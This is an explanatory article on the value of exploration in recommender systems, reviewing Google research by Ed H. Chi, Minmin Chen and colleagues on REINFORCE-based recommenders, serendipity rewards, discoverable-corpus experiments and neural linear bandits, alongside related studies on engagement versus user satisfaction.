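# Ed H. Chi and colleagues on the value of exploration in recommender systems

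## What exploration is, and why people disagree about its value

A recommender system is software that chooses which few items to show each person from a collection too large to look through. It might pick the next videos on YouTube or the songs in a playlist. Most recommenders learn from records of what people clicked, watched or bought. Exploration means deliberately showing items with little such data, while exploitation means showing the items that already have the best record. Space on the page is limited, so more exploration means less exploitation, and people who build recommenders disagree about how valuable exploration is, who benefits from it and how soon.

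Researchers at Google have tested the value of exploration in live experiments on platforms with billions of users. In *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) argued that exploration can improve the experience of the people who receive it, and fairly soon. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued that its long-term value comes through the range of content that finds an audience. Ed H. Chi, who is VP of Research at Google DeepMind according to his website, co-wrote both papers and the later ones that bring in language models. Minmin Chen, also a co-author of both, is described in an invited-speaker biography as the leader of a Google Brain team on reinforcement learning and online learning for recommenders. Chi is the last of eight authors in 2021 and the eleventh of fifteen in 2024, while Chen is first in 2021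 and last in 2024, but author order does not establish who had which idea.

Chi's own talks touch on related problems. The abstract of his 2020 solo keynote, published in the proceedings of ACM's web search and data mining conference (*WSDM '20*), opens with missing data and the lopsided popularity of items. Another abstract from that year, on WSDM's *Welcome and Keynote* page, lists reinforcement learning and diversification among Google's advances but doesn't mention exploration. His 2026 keynote, *The Future of Personalized Universal Assistant*, is about AI assistants. The evidence for his view of exploration comes from papers he wrote with others, so each paper's claims belong to all its authors.

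### How a large recommender works

No system can run a detailed model over billions of items each time someone opens an app, so large recommenders work in stages. On the short-video platform that Su and colleagues describe, several retrieval systems first pick promising candidates from a collection of billions. A ranking model then scores the remaining hundreds, for example by how likely the user is to watch the video to the end. The last stage, packing, arranges the page to include different kinds of content and serve the platform's business goals.

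Engineers can add exploration at any of these stages, and the choice affects what an experiment can show. Chen and colleagues changed one retrieval system, which picked hundreds of candidates from 10 million items. A separate system then ranked those candidates along with others, so an unusual candidate could still be filtered out before any user saw it. Su and colleagues made changes closer to what users see. In one experiment they reserved slots for new and little-seen videos, and in another they added random variation to the ranking scores.

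### The feedback loop

Exploration is meant to keep a recommender system from neglecting a topic because of too little evidence. Suppose a user would click on 30% of the cooking videos and 40% of the astronomy videos that a system showed her. So far it has shown her 100 cooking videos, which got 30 clicks, and two astronomy videos, which got none. Even at a 40% click rate, two misses in a row happen 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). If the system always shows the topic with the higher click rate so far, it will now show her only cooking. At 20 videos a day, she will click on about six, but she would have clicked on about eight if they were astronomy videos. Each day also adds 20 cooking records and no astronomy records that could correct the mistake.

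If the system now reserves one slot a day for astronomy, the expected count after 30 days is 12 clicks in 32 showings, about 38%, and astronomy overtakes cooking. But if the guess is wrong and her true rate for astronomy is 10%, those 30 slots would bring three clicks instead of the nine cooking would have brought, a loss of six out of about 180 that month.

Items also face this problem. A new video without viewers has no record, so a system that relies on records will not recommend it. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated recommenders that train on the behaviour of people who already receive recommendations. They found that users grew more alike without getting more out of the system. Whether real platforms narrow people's consumption in this way is a separate empirical question.

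### The REINFORCE recommender

The 2021 experiments start from a recommender that Minmin Chen, Chi and four colleagues published in 2019, in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992, and Chen's abstract for an invited talk describes scaling it to YouTube's production system.

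The recommender works as follows. A user's history is a list of past pages: which items the system showed, which one the user chose, if any, and how the user responded. A recurrent neural network reads this list event by event and condenses it into a string of numbers, the user's state $u_s$. Each item $a$ has a string of numbers of its own, $v_a$. Multiplying the two strings position by position and adding up the products gives a score for each item, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

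$$\pi(a \mid s)=\frac{\exp(u_s^\top v_a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(u_s^\top v_{a'})}$$

Three items that score 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. This rule, which turns the system's data on a user into a probability for each item, is called the policy.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the reward a user's whole future brings, with later rewards counting for less. The credit for an item shown at time $t$ is

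$$R_t=\mathbb{1}[r_t>0]\sum_{t'=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,t'-t}\,r_{t'}$$

where $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$ is a discount below 1. If an item earns 1, the next earns nothing and the one after that earns 1, then with $\gamma=0.9$ the first item gets 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. The bracketed condition withholds all credit from an item that the user ignored, whatever happened later.

The feedback loop also affects the training records, because an older policy, $\beta$, chose what people could react to. The 2019 paper therefore weights each record by $\pi/\beta$. If the new policy would show an item 20% of the time and the old one showed it 5% of the time, its record counts four times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) retells the paper's demonstration with ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the old system showed the worst items most. Without the correction, the learned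 policy shows each item in proportion to its value times its past exposure, which works out to about 14% each for the items worth 5 and 6 and less than 5% for the best. With it, the policy finds the best item.

A second adjustment, the "top-K" of the title, adapts the method to choosing a set of items. In a simulation with one item worth 10, another worth 9 and the rest worth 1, the plain correction put nearly all the probability on the best item, while a version for sets of two left roughly 40% on the second-best. The approach is still in use. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) starts from the same objective and multiplies the weights across several steps.

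Reweighting can't help with items the old system never showed, though, because they left no record. A system has to show them first. The Google system already does some of this. It fills part of its list with the most probable items and draws the rest at random according to the policy. Chen and colleagues kept this arrangement in both arms of all their live tests, so their results compare more exploration with a little and don't show how a system with none would have done.

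### Four ways to score a set of recommendations

Exploration would nearly always look like a mistake if the only aim were to predict the next click. Chen and colleagues scored recommendations on four qualities, two of which depend on grouping items by topic. They formed the topics by counting how often users consumed two items one after the other, computing a position for each item from those counts, and sorting the items into 10,000 clusters. So a "topic" is a group of items with overlapping audiences, whatever their subject.

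*Accuracy* is how well the recommended items match those the user goes on to choose. The metric is mean average precision over 50 items, which is higher when the chosen items are nearer the top. If a user chooses the first and fourth items on a list, the precision is 1 out of 1 at the first item and 2 out of 4 at the fourth, so the average is 0.75. The score is the mean of these averages over all users.

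*Diversity* is how much the items in a set differ from each other. It equals one minus the share of pairs whose items have the same topic. In a set of three items, for example, if only two share a topic, then one of the three possible pairs matches and diversity is 0.67.

*Novelty* is how unpopular the recommended items are among all users. Each item gets a "self-information" of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the share of users who have consumed it. With natural logarithms, an item that one person in 10 has used scores 2.3, and one that only one in 10,000 has used scores 9.2. The policy's novelty is the average over all items, weighted by the probability of showing each. (Later papers from the group use the word for something else, the share of recommendations from interests new to the particular user.)

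A recommendation is *serendipitous* if the user likes the item and it lies outside every topic in that user's history. A John Lennon song does not surprise a Beatles listener, however much the listener enjoys it. A worldwide hit in a genre the listener has never tried can be serendipitous, even though it is too popular to count as novel. About four in every hundred items the unmodified system recommended were serendipitous, a score of 0.037.

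Showing items at random raises diversity and novelty, but not accuracy or serendipity, which require that the user liked the item. When researchers compute accuracy and serendipity from old logs, an item that the previous system never showed to a user has no recorded like and counts as a miss. These offline scores therefore probably understate what an exploring system would find.

### Three kinds of exploration

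In the talk *Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2022), Minmin Chen divided exploration by what it looks for. System exploration shows users new and rarely seen items within their known interests. User exploration looks for interests the system has not yet found, or introduces users to new ones. Online exploration supports both by using feedback as it arrives to correct the errors a model makes when it must predict beyond its data.

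Chen's first heading combines two distinct purposes. One is to gather data where the model has little, which is the usual sense of system exploration. The other is to give new or little-seen items enough exposure to find an audience, which Su and colleagues call item exploration. A single recommendation can serve several purposes at once. Showing the cooking viewer an astronomy video from an unknown channel tests her interests, gives the channel a chance and adds a data point. But people with different purposes in mind will look for the payoff in different places, and this causes a good part of the disagreement.

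### Four views of its value

The traditional view treats exploration as an investment. It comes from research on "bandits", problems modelled on a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. This research measures regret, the total reward lost over time by not making the best choice at each step. The cooking viewer's system loses two clicks a day for as long as it runs, so its regret grows without end, whereas a few exploratory slots would have lost little and then stopped the loss. Good methods also limit the loss from exploring. Thompson sampling draws a random value for each item from the range its data still allow and shows the item with the highest value, so exploration fades as evidence accumulates. *Learning to Interact*, a NeurIPS talk abstract, describes a self-fulfilling prophecy in advertising, where a high placement produces the clicks that justify it. It proposes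 controlled randomisation, reused so cleverly that very little is necessary. On this view, users do lose something now, but a better model makes up for it later. Su and colleagues accept the proofs but doubt that they carry over to industrial systems, where feedback is noisy and late.

Chen and colleagues dispute that users have to wait to benefit from exploration. They argue that people tire of similar recommendations and value qualities besides accuracy, so a system that only learns more about known tastes already serves them badly, and exploration is part of serving them well. Their claim depends on the kind of exploration. Their main method gives extra reward for an item from a new topic only if the user liked it, so it seeks serendipity rather than novelty alone. In live tests, this method raised the platform's measure of user enjoyment, even though accuracy had fallen in offline tests.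 Google's own abstract for *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems*, listed under Xu, Le and colleagues (2021), claims these benefits for exploration in general. The published paper limits the claim to user exploration, which is the version the experiments can support.

Su and colleagues accept that recommending uncertain items often reduces engagement in the short run, but they look for a benefit in the pool of content. When a system only exploits, a small slice of the collection takes most of the interactions, and a good new video may never reach its first hundred viewers. Extra exposure lets the video build a record. The system can then recommend it on its merits to everyone it suits, including people who never saw an exploratory recommendation. An ordinary A/B test, which assigns users at random to the old system or the new one, doesn't measure this gain. Both groups draw on the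 same collection, so a video that one group discovers also becomes available to the other, while only the exploring group loses engagement. Using a different experimental design, Su and colleagues found that exploration enlarged the pool. In a separate test, they found that shrinking the pool left fewer satisfied users.

A sceptic can build a case from the same papers. Personalisation exists because an item picked at random from 10 million is almost always wrong for the person who gets it, and most items outside someone's known interests are there because that person does not care for them. Chen and colleagues also tried a blunter method, which pushes the policy towards equal probabilities for all items. It made recommendations more diverse and novel without significantly improving users' enjoyment, and at a stronger setting the live results were slightly worse. Su and colleagues report that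 ordinary tests of exploration often give neutral or negative results, and acknowledge that enlarging a pool of content may stop helping beyond some size. Since working recommenders already contain some randomness, a sceptic can accept that exploration has value and still argue that adding more brings diminishing returns. A platform that adds more accepts a loss it can measure this week for a gain that comes months later, through a better model or a larger pool, and has to be inferred.

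## Does exploration help the people who receive it?

To test their claim that exploration benefits users directly, Chen and colleagues made three changes to the REINFORCE recommender and tried them first on past records and then in live experiments.

### Three ways to make a recommender explore

The simplest change is an entropy bonus. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities:

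$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

A policy that gives three items probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9% has an entropy of 0.83 (using natural logarithms). One that gives each item a third has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three items. Chen and colleagues added the entropy, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the total that training maximises. A larger $\alpha$ pushes the policy closer to equal probabilities for all 10 million items. The entropy term does not depend on whether the user would like the items whose probabilities it raises.

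The new-topic reward is more selective. If a user likes an item from a topic that does not appear in their recent history, training multiplies the credit for that item by a constant $c$:

$$R_t=\begin{cases}c\cdot R^e_t & \text{if the item is from a new topic}\\ R^e_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $R^e_t$ is the credit the item would ordinarily earn. The live test used $c=4$ and counted the past seven days as recent.

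Reinforcement learning researchers more often add a bonus for surprise than multiply the return. With $c=4$, multiplication turns a surprise's return of 2 into 8 and leaves a return of 0 at 0. If training instead added 3 points for every surprise, the 2 would become 5 and the 0 would become 3. The system would then learn to prefer a surprise the user disliked, worth 3, to a familiar item the user enjoyed, worth 2. Multiplication also favours the best surprises. Returns of 1 and 5 become 4 and 20, whereas an added bonus would leave them 4 points apart.

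A topic counts as "new" here even if the user last enjoyed it eight days ago. When Chen and colleagues extended the window from a week to a year, the share of training records that earned the extra credit fell from 19% to 12%. More than a third of the records that earned it under the seven-day rule therefore involved topics the user had already enjoyed within the past year, so the live system was partly learning to bring back old interests.

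The third change adds a flag to the user's history, marking each liked item from a new topic. When someone who usually watches cooking videos enjoys one about astronomy, the system can learn more about her than it would from another cooking video, and the flag helps the network distinguish the two. Chen and colleagues checked this by examining the network's input gate, which controls how much each event changes the user's state. The flag barely changed the gate's average value for liked items from new topics (0.174 without it, 0.177 with it) but lowered the average for other events from 0.159 to 0.141, so its main effect was to make the network update less after routine events.

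### Results on past records

Chen and colleagues used nearly a billion user histories, held out 1% of them for scoring and ran each comparison three times. The table gives the average scores, with changes from the baseline in brackets.

| System | Accuracy | Topic diversity | Topic serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.070 | 0.784 | 0.037 |
| Entropy bonus, α = 0.1 | 0.064 (−9%) | 0.817 (+4%) | 0.038 (+3%) |
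| Entropy bonus, α = 0.5 | 0.053 (−24%) | 0.861 (+10%) | 0.033 (−11%) |
| New-topic reward | 0.063 (−10%) | 0.860 (+10%) | 0.044 (+19%) |
| New-topic reward with flag | 0.063 (−10%) | 0.859 (+10%) | 0.046 (+24%) |

(The paper's text puts the accuracy loss from the new-topic reward at 13.7%, but the scores work out to 10%.)

All four exploring systems lost accuracy, and only the two with the new-topic reward clearly gained serendipity. The gain was less than one extra serendipitous item per hundred. The reward raised serendipity but hardly changed novelty, so Chen and colleagues conclude that obscure items are not necessarily more serendipitous than popular ones. The flag without the reward had little effect, with accuracy at 0.073, diversity at 0.785 and serendipity at 0.038.

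### Results with live users

The entropy bonus did not significantly raise the platform's measure of enjoyment. The new-topic reward, which ran for six weeks, raised both enjoyment and the number of days users came back. The flag ran for two weeks against a control group that already had the new-topic reward, and it raised both measures further.

Users with the new-topic reward also engaged with more topics each week than the control group, and the gap widened over the six weeks. If the change had appealed to people only because it was different, the gap would probably have narrowed.

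To study longer-term effects, Chen and colleagues sorted users into four activity levels by how many days they had used the platform over 14 days. "Casual" users, for example, were active on one to four days. In the flag test, significantly more casual users became "core" users than in the control group. This is the paper's main evidence on long-term experience, but the test lasted only two weeks, so it can't show whether the new core users stayed active. It also measured only the effect of adding the flag to a system that already explored, not whether exploration itself turns casual users into regular ones.

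Later evidence on that broader question is correlational. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) examines barely active users, about 4% of whom later became more active and stayed so. Deep engagement with diverse content predicted this shift even after the researchers controlled for how much each user had been shown, but several shallower signals did not. However, users may browse more widely because they are already becoming more interested in the platform.

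### Is serendipity the cause?

Chen and colleagues hypothesise that serendipity produced the live gains. At $\alpha=0.5$, the entropy bonus gave as much diversity as the new-topic reward and more novelty, but it did not increase users' enjoyment of the platform. The new-topic reward was less accurate than the baseline. Serendipity was the only one of the four qualities on which the new-topic reward beat both the baseline and the entropy bonus.

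Neither entropy setting matches the new-topic reward on both accuracy and diversity. The stronger setting has the same diversity but much lower accuracy, and the weaker one has about the same accuracy but less than half the gain in diversity. The comparison therefore doesn't rule out that users simply like diversity and dislike irrelevant items, and that serendipity plays no separate part.

A rough calculation shows that this rival explanation can fit the live tests. It subtracts one point for each percent of accuracy lost and adds two for each percent of diversity gained. The weaker entropy bonus scores about 0, the stronger one about −5 and the new-topic reward about +9. In the live tests, the weaker bonus brought no significant gain, the stronger one did slightly worse and the new-topic reward clearly helped. The weights are invented to fit these results, so they are not evidence about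 what users want, but they show that the three results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The flag test is better evidence for serendipity. The flag raised serendipity from 0.044 to 0.046 while accuracy and diversity barely changed, and enjoyment rose. Under the rival explanation, enjoyment should not have changed. Still, two extra serendipitous items per thousand is a small increase to explain a visible rise in enjoyment, and the flag also changed how the system responds to every event in a user's history. It may have improved recommendations in a way that none of the four measures captures.

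Chen and colleagues also ran a live test that defined surprise by content provider, such as a particular food blogger, instead of by topic. Enjoyment did not change, and they infer that new topics matter more to users than new providers. But in the offline tests, the provider version had lower accuracy (0.059) and much lower topic diversity (0.807) than the topic version, so this result also fits the rival explanation. A cleaner test would vary recommendations among topics the user already likes, matching the new-topic system's accuracy and diversity but with no more serendipity than the baseline.

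*Bursting Filter Bubble* (2025) also reports gains from serendipity. It describes a recommender that uses language models to find serendipitous items for shoppers. Its developers kept a small share of traffic free of these items for a long-term comparison, and found that the items improved engagement, click-through and revenue. This supports recommending serendipitous items, though they probably also made the recommendations more diverse, which could explain some of the gains.

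### Are people who come back better off?

Enjoyment and return visits are the platform's own measures of success, and Chen and colleagues do not explain how the platform calculates enjoyment. People may return out of habit, or keep watching things they would rather not have seen. A year later, some of the same researchers acknowledged in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) that defining good long-term experience was still an active research area, and they treated return visits as one aspect of that experience.

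Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement with what people say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first 10 tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the 10 latest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Yet users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological ones, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets.

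This compares two ways of ranking posts at one moment, neither of which was designed to explore. It shows that time on a platform can rise with almost no rise in what people say they value, but it doesn't show that Chen and colleagues' users were worse off. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young adults who engaged with low-quality posts despite wanting better ones. Because they chose people with this mismatch, the interviews show how users explain it but can't show how common it is.

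The objection also arises in a field experiment closer to exploration, run on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign of videos in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. For a week in 2022, the platform raised the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random group of users, and stopped for each user once one of them had appeared. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

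Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration". They argue that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it, and that the boosted videos supplied the missing data. Afterwards, users' feeds shifted towards celebrity entertainment and related categories such as games and anime. Live-stream viewing, which was not part of the campaign, stayed the same. If they are right, exploration helped the system find content that people wanted to watch, but people watched it during the hours when the campaign was meant to get them to sleep. Judged only by time spent on the platform, the campaign would count as a success.

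Defenders of engagement measures can reply that satisfaction and engagement often rise together. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a 2025 study of Netflix, the researchers accept that higher retention should reflect greater benefit to consumers, but decline to put a precise value on that benefit. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of experts from seven platforms, who agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve retention. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a seven-day live test on a short-video platform in which a model trained on satisfaction questionnaires raised both reported satisfaction and watch time.

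These results show that a platform can ask people what they like without losing their attention, but they don't show that gaining attention makes people more satisfied. The evidence for the new-topic reward would be stronger if users who received it had also said in surveys that they were glad to see the new topics.

Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) ran a smaller experiment that did measure visits and satisfaction separately, reported in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*. They divided 1,859 active users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender, into those with narrow and those with diverse tastes. For six weeks, some users saw an extra row of broader recommendations, and others saw the same row with a slider to adjust how broad it was. Users with narrow tastes who had the slider logged in 8.3 times a month, compared with 5.7 in the control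 group. They still logged in more often in the three months after the slider was removed.

Users with diverse tastes kept logging in but showed signs of lower satisfaction. In the three months after the test, those who had seen the extra row added 0.52 films per visit to their wishlists, against 0.88 in the control group. Their average ratings were also lower, 2.71 against 2.94, though that difference was borderline. Sun and colleagues tested many measures, so chance may account for some of these results. But login figures alone would not have revealed the possible harm to this group.

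### How much exploration is too much?

Even people who benefit from some exploration may not want more. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define saturation as the point where additional exploration stops making recommendations more useful to the user. If $E$ is the amount of exploration and $U$ is its usefulness, a user has reached saturation when

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[U]}{\partial E}\le 0$$

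They looked for this point in a million film ratings from MovieLens and 19 million listening records from Last.fm. For each of four standard recommenders, they grouped recommendation lists by how varied their content was and counted how often a list contained the item the user chose next. On the music data, this hit rate fell steadily as variety increased for one recommender, while for another it rose and then levelled off. The curves were flatter on the film data. Users with short histories reached saturation earliest.

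However, the hit rate measures accuracy, and Chen and colleagues found that enjoyment can rise while accuracy falls. Judged by hit rate, the new-topic reward would have looked harmful. Ayiku and colleagues also didn't vary exploration themselves. They compared lists that happened to differ, and the people who received more varied lists may have been harder to predict anyway. They placed each user's saturation point at the first increase in variety that brought no gain. With few records per user, an increase can easily show no gain by chance, which may explain part of the result for short histories.

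An older experiment gives stronger evidence of a limit because it directly varied the amount of exploration. In *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018) asked over 600 people to choose a film from a fictional streaming service. The service recommended five films at a time, and the researchers replaced between none and all five with random films. According to *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, a Microsoft blog post about the study, one or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant or helpful people found the recommendations, but ratings dropped beyond a fairly sharp threshold. People also interacted less with the recommendations, so heavy exploration left the system with less data to learn from.

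Random films are close to a worst case, so people might accept more exploration if a system chose the films well. But the study covered a single choice, and people could ignore one odd film among five, whereas a short-video app that plays one video at a time makes the user deal with each one. Two slots in five is therefore not a safe level for every platform.

In Chen and colleagues' own results, serendipity rose slightly and then fell as the entropy bonus increased. It was 0.037 with no bonus ($\alpha = 0$), 0.038 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.033 at 0.5, 0.029 at 1 and 0.021 at 10. Diversity kept rising, but more and more of the new items were ones the user did not want.

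The right amount of exploration probably also differs between people, though the studies don't agree on how. Ayiku and colleagues would give less exploration to users with short histories. But the conversion result suggests that casual users, many of whom presumably have short histories, can respond well to a system that puts more emphasis on new interests. In the MovieLens experiment, people with narrow tastes gained most, but Sun and colleagues had included only people who were already active users.

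The new-topic reward deals with part of this problem, since it gives no extra credit for new topics that users dislike. A system trained this way can learn to offer fewer new topics to the kinds of users who rarely respond to them. But $c$ still sets how strongly the system favours new topics that users like, and Chen and colleagues report a live result for only one value, 4. Users might have enjoyed a system with $c=2$ just as much, or grown tired of one with $c=8$.

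## Does exploration help by widening the pool of content?

Su and colleagues argue that exploration helps more videos find an audience, and that a platform with more such videos keeps more of its users satisfied. They tested each claim in a separate live experiment.

### Counting the videos that find an audience

In an ordinary A/B test, both groups share one pool of content, so Su and colleagues split the content as well as the users. The treatment group might consist of 5% of users and 5% of videos, and the control group of a different 5% of each. Users in one group could not see the other group's videos. The percentages have to match because if 5% of users explored the whole pool, each new video would get only about a twentieth of the exploratory showings it would get after a full launch. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper that Chi and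 Minmin Chen co-wrote, used the same design. Its experiments often kept all of a creator's videos in one group so that success in one group could not affect the other.

Chi and colleagues measured the *discoverable corpus*, the number of videos that get a set number of positive interactions within a set time after their exploration boost ends. Counting interactions during the boost would raise the measure almost automatically, since a video with 2,000 guaranteed showings will usually get some likes however poor it is. Excluding them means that a video counts only if the main recommender keeps showing it to people who like it.

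Su and colleagues reserved slots for fresh and tail content in the treatment group and compared its discoverable corpus with the control group's:

| Positive interactions required | Time allowed | Change in discoverable corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| 10 thousand | 3 months | +48.2% |
| 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

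For every 100 videos that reached the lowest threshold in the control group, about 219 did so in the treatment group. More surprisingly, the increase was about as large at 10 million interactions as at 10 thousand, although one might expect exploration to produce many videos with small audiences and few hits. Far fewer videos reach the highest thresholds, so the figures there are based on smaller counts.

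Widening the pool of content slightly reduces engagement. In a one-month test of a single reserved slot, Wang and colleagues found that total time on the platform fell by 0.12%, while time spent on small creators' videos rose by 5.5%. *Online Matching* (Yi, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), which Chi and Minmin Chen also co-wrote, reports that enlarging the set of fresh videos that viewers saw on YouTube reduced engagement by 0.05%.

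### Does a larger pool satisfy more users?

The split experiment is a poor guide to users' satisfaction, because its users can see only a small fraction of the platform's videos. For the second step, Su and colleagues instead hid a random part of the pool from one group of users for four weeks and compared them with users who could see everything. Because the removal was random, it shrank the pool without changing its mix of good and bad videos. The group with the smaller pool had fewer satisfied daily users, and the gap widened over time.

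But removing random videos is not the reverse of exploring. Hiding a tenth of the pool takes away roughly a tenth of each viewer's favourites, while exploration adds videos the recommender would have passed over, many of which will suit the viewer less well than what she already gets. Removing videos could therefore overstate the value of exploration. It could also understate it, since new videos keep a pool from going stale and may be worth more than the average one.

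Su and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the size of the pool and the number of satisfied users, but they warn that it may hold only within a certain range. A viewer with 100 good cooking videos to choose from probably gains more from another 100 than a viewer who already has a million. Su and colleagues also don't report which videos lost attention to the newly successful ones. Viewers have limited time, so some of that attention must have come from other videos. Viewers lost little if those were near-copies of popular clips, but if they were good videos from mid-sized creators, part of the growth was only attention moving from some good videos to others.

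The YouTube researchers ran a second test that comes closer to what exploration does, because it added explored videos instead of removing random ones. They used at most 2% of traffic to try out fresh videos and recommended the most successful ones to everyone else. In the largest version, satisfied engagement fell by 0.19% for the 2% of traffic that explored and rose by 0.15% for the rest, for an average gain of about 0.14%. Daily active users rose by 0.04% over several weeks.

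This was an ordinary user-split test, so some of the discoveries probably also reached the control group, making the gain look smaller. But the new system typically learned from a viewer's reaction within 45 minutes, and part of its advantage may come from that speed. When Yi and colleagues added a 40-minute delay, the total reward from explored videos dropped by 23%.

At Pinterest, a platform for saving and sharing images, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) rejected the split-content design in *PinEqualizer*. Dividing all the content across search and several kinds of recommendation would take too many resources, and users confined to part of the pool can't show how users of the full pool would react. They instead kept one group of users from seeing anything created after the test began. For everyone else, they hid an equal amount of content at random, so both groups had pools of the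 same size and differed only in whether the pool included new material.

The group with new content had more successful sessions, and this advantage was 24% larger in 2025 than in 2024 in North America and 49% larger elsewhere. These figures describe growth in the advantage, so if new content had added 1% to successful sessions in North America in 2024, it would have added 1.24% in 2025. The design avoids the main weakness of random removal, but it overstates the benefit of exploration because the group that lost access to new content also lost some that would have found an audience without special help.

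### What creators do with the exposure

Exploration can also enlarge the pool by encouraging creators to make more content. In Wang and colleagues' test, creators in the treatment group uploaded more than those in the control group, and the difference tended to grow over the month.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Creator-Side Recommender System*, measured this effect on Kwai, a short-video app with over 10 million creators. Their system looks for 200 suitable viewers for each new video, rather than looking for videos to suit each viewer. It gives more weight to expected likes and comments than to watch time, because creators can't see how long someone watched. The researchers reserved 2% of all showings for the system's choices and split both users and creators into treatment and control groups. After 21 days, the treatment group had 2.9% more creators posting on a given day, and the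 user measures had not fallen. The control system already favoured little-seen videos, so the gain came from matching them to viewers better.

More uploads do not necessarily mean better ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a game between creators whose future exposure depends on how their current work performs. Under two standard learning algorithms, Hedge and EXP3, creators' effort approaches zero in the long run. These algorithms typically learn more slowly over time, so a good video does less and less for its creator's future exposure. Hu and colleagues also designed algorithms that reward effort, so the problem lies in how a system learns.

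A platform may have reason to promote weak content even when it has nothing left to learn. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that earns its money from advertising and whose creators work harder when more people watch. The most profitable algorithm shows viewers some videos that are not worth their time, because the extra audience motivates creators to make better videos, which attract more attention. It gives no audience to creators below a cut-off in ability, but a substantial one to those just above it. Viewers lose some time to weak videos but also benefit from the improvement in quality. When the platform can't observe how much each viewer values quality, its choices can differ from what would be best for viewers.

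*Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems* (2021), an earlier paper from the Google group, studied a similar trade-off in a simulation. Its REINFORCE recommender values each recommendation by its benefit to the user plus its effect on the creator. A hundred extra views might keep a newcomer posting but make no difference to a popular creator, so such a system has a reason to favour the newcomer when the user would be about equally happy with either.

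### Building exploration into the ranking model

Reserved slots leave the rest of the page unchanged. To explore there too, Su and colleagues adapted the ranking model with a method called the neural linear bandit, which estimates how uncertain each score is and sometimes ranks videos with uncertain scores higher.

The system first trains its neural network as usual. The network's last layer condenses everything the model knows about a user and a video into a list of numbers, $\phi$, from which it computes the score. The method treats the step from $\phi$ to the score as a linear regression, because statisticians have a simple formula for the uncertainty of a linear regression. For this it needs a matrix that adds up the past cases:

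$$A=\lambda I+\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix invertible. The inverse, $A^{-1}$, is the covariance matrix of the regression's weights, up to a scale factor $\sigma^2$. The standard deviation of a new score is then

$$s=\sigma\sqrt{\phi^\top A^{-1}\phi}$$

This standard deviation is smaller when the records contain more similar cases. Suppose $\phi$ has only two numbers, and the records contain 99 cases of (1, 0) and 3 cases of (0, 1). With $\lambda=1$, the matrix has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With $\sigma=0.2$, a video of the first kind has a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt{100}=0.02$, and one of the second kind has $0.2/\sqrt{4}=0.10$.

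The system then draws a random score for each video from a normal distribution with the network's prediction as its mean and $s$ as its standard deviation. It ranks the videos by these draws, a form of Thompson sampling. If the familiar video has a predicted score of 0.50 and the unfamiliar one 0.45, a system that only exploits always ranks the familiar one first. With standard deviations of 0.02 for the familiar video and 0.10 for the unfamiliar one, the difference between the two draws has a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.102, so the unfamiliar video ranks first about 31% of the time. If 96 more cases of its kind arrive and its prediction stays at 0.45, its standard deviation also falls to 0.02, and it ranks first only about 4% of the time.

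In live tests, the method increased the discoverable corpus by 5.33% or 5.66%, depending on how it was counted, and users engaged with 1.25% more topics. These gains are much smaller than those from reserved slots, likely in part because a ranking model can explore only among the candidates it receives, whereas a reserved slot brings in videos the earlier stages would have left out. A follow-up, *Multi-Task Neural Linear Bandit for Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2024), extends the method to models that predict several kinds of feedback at once.

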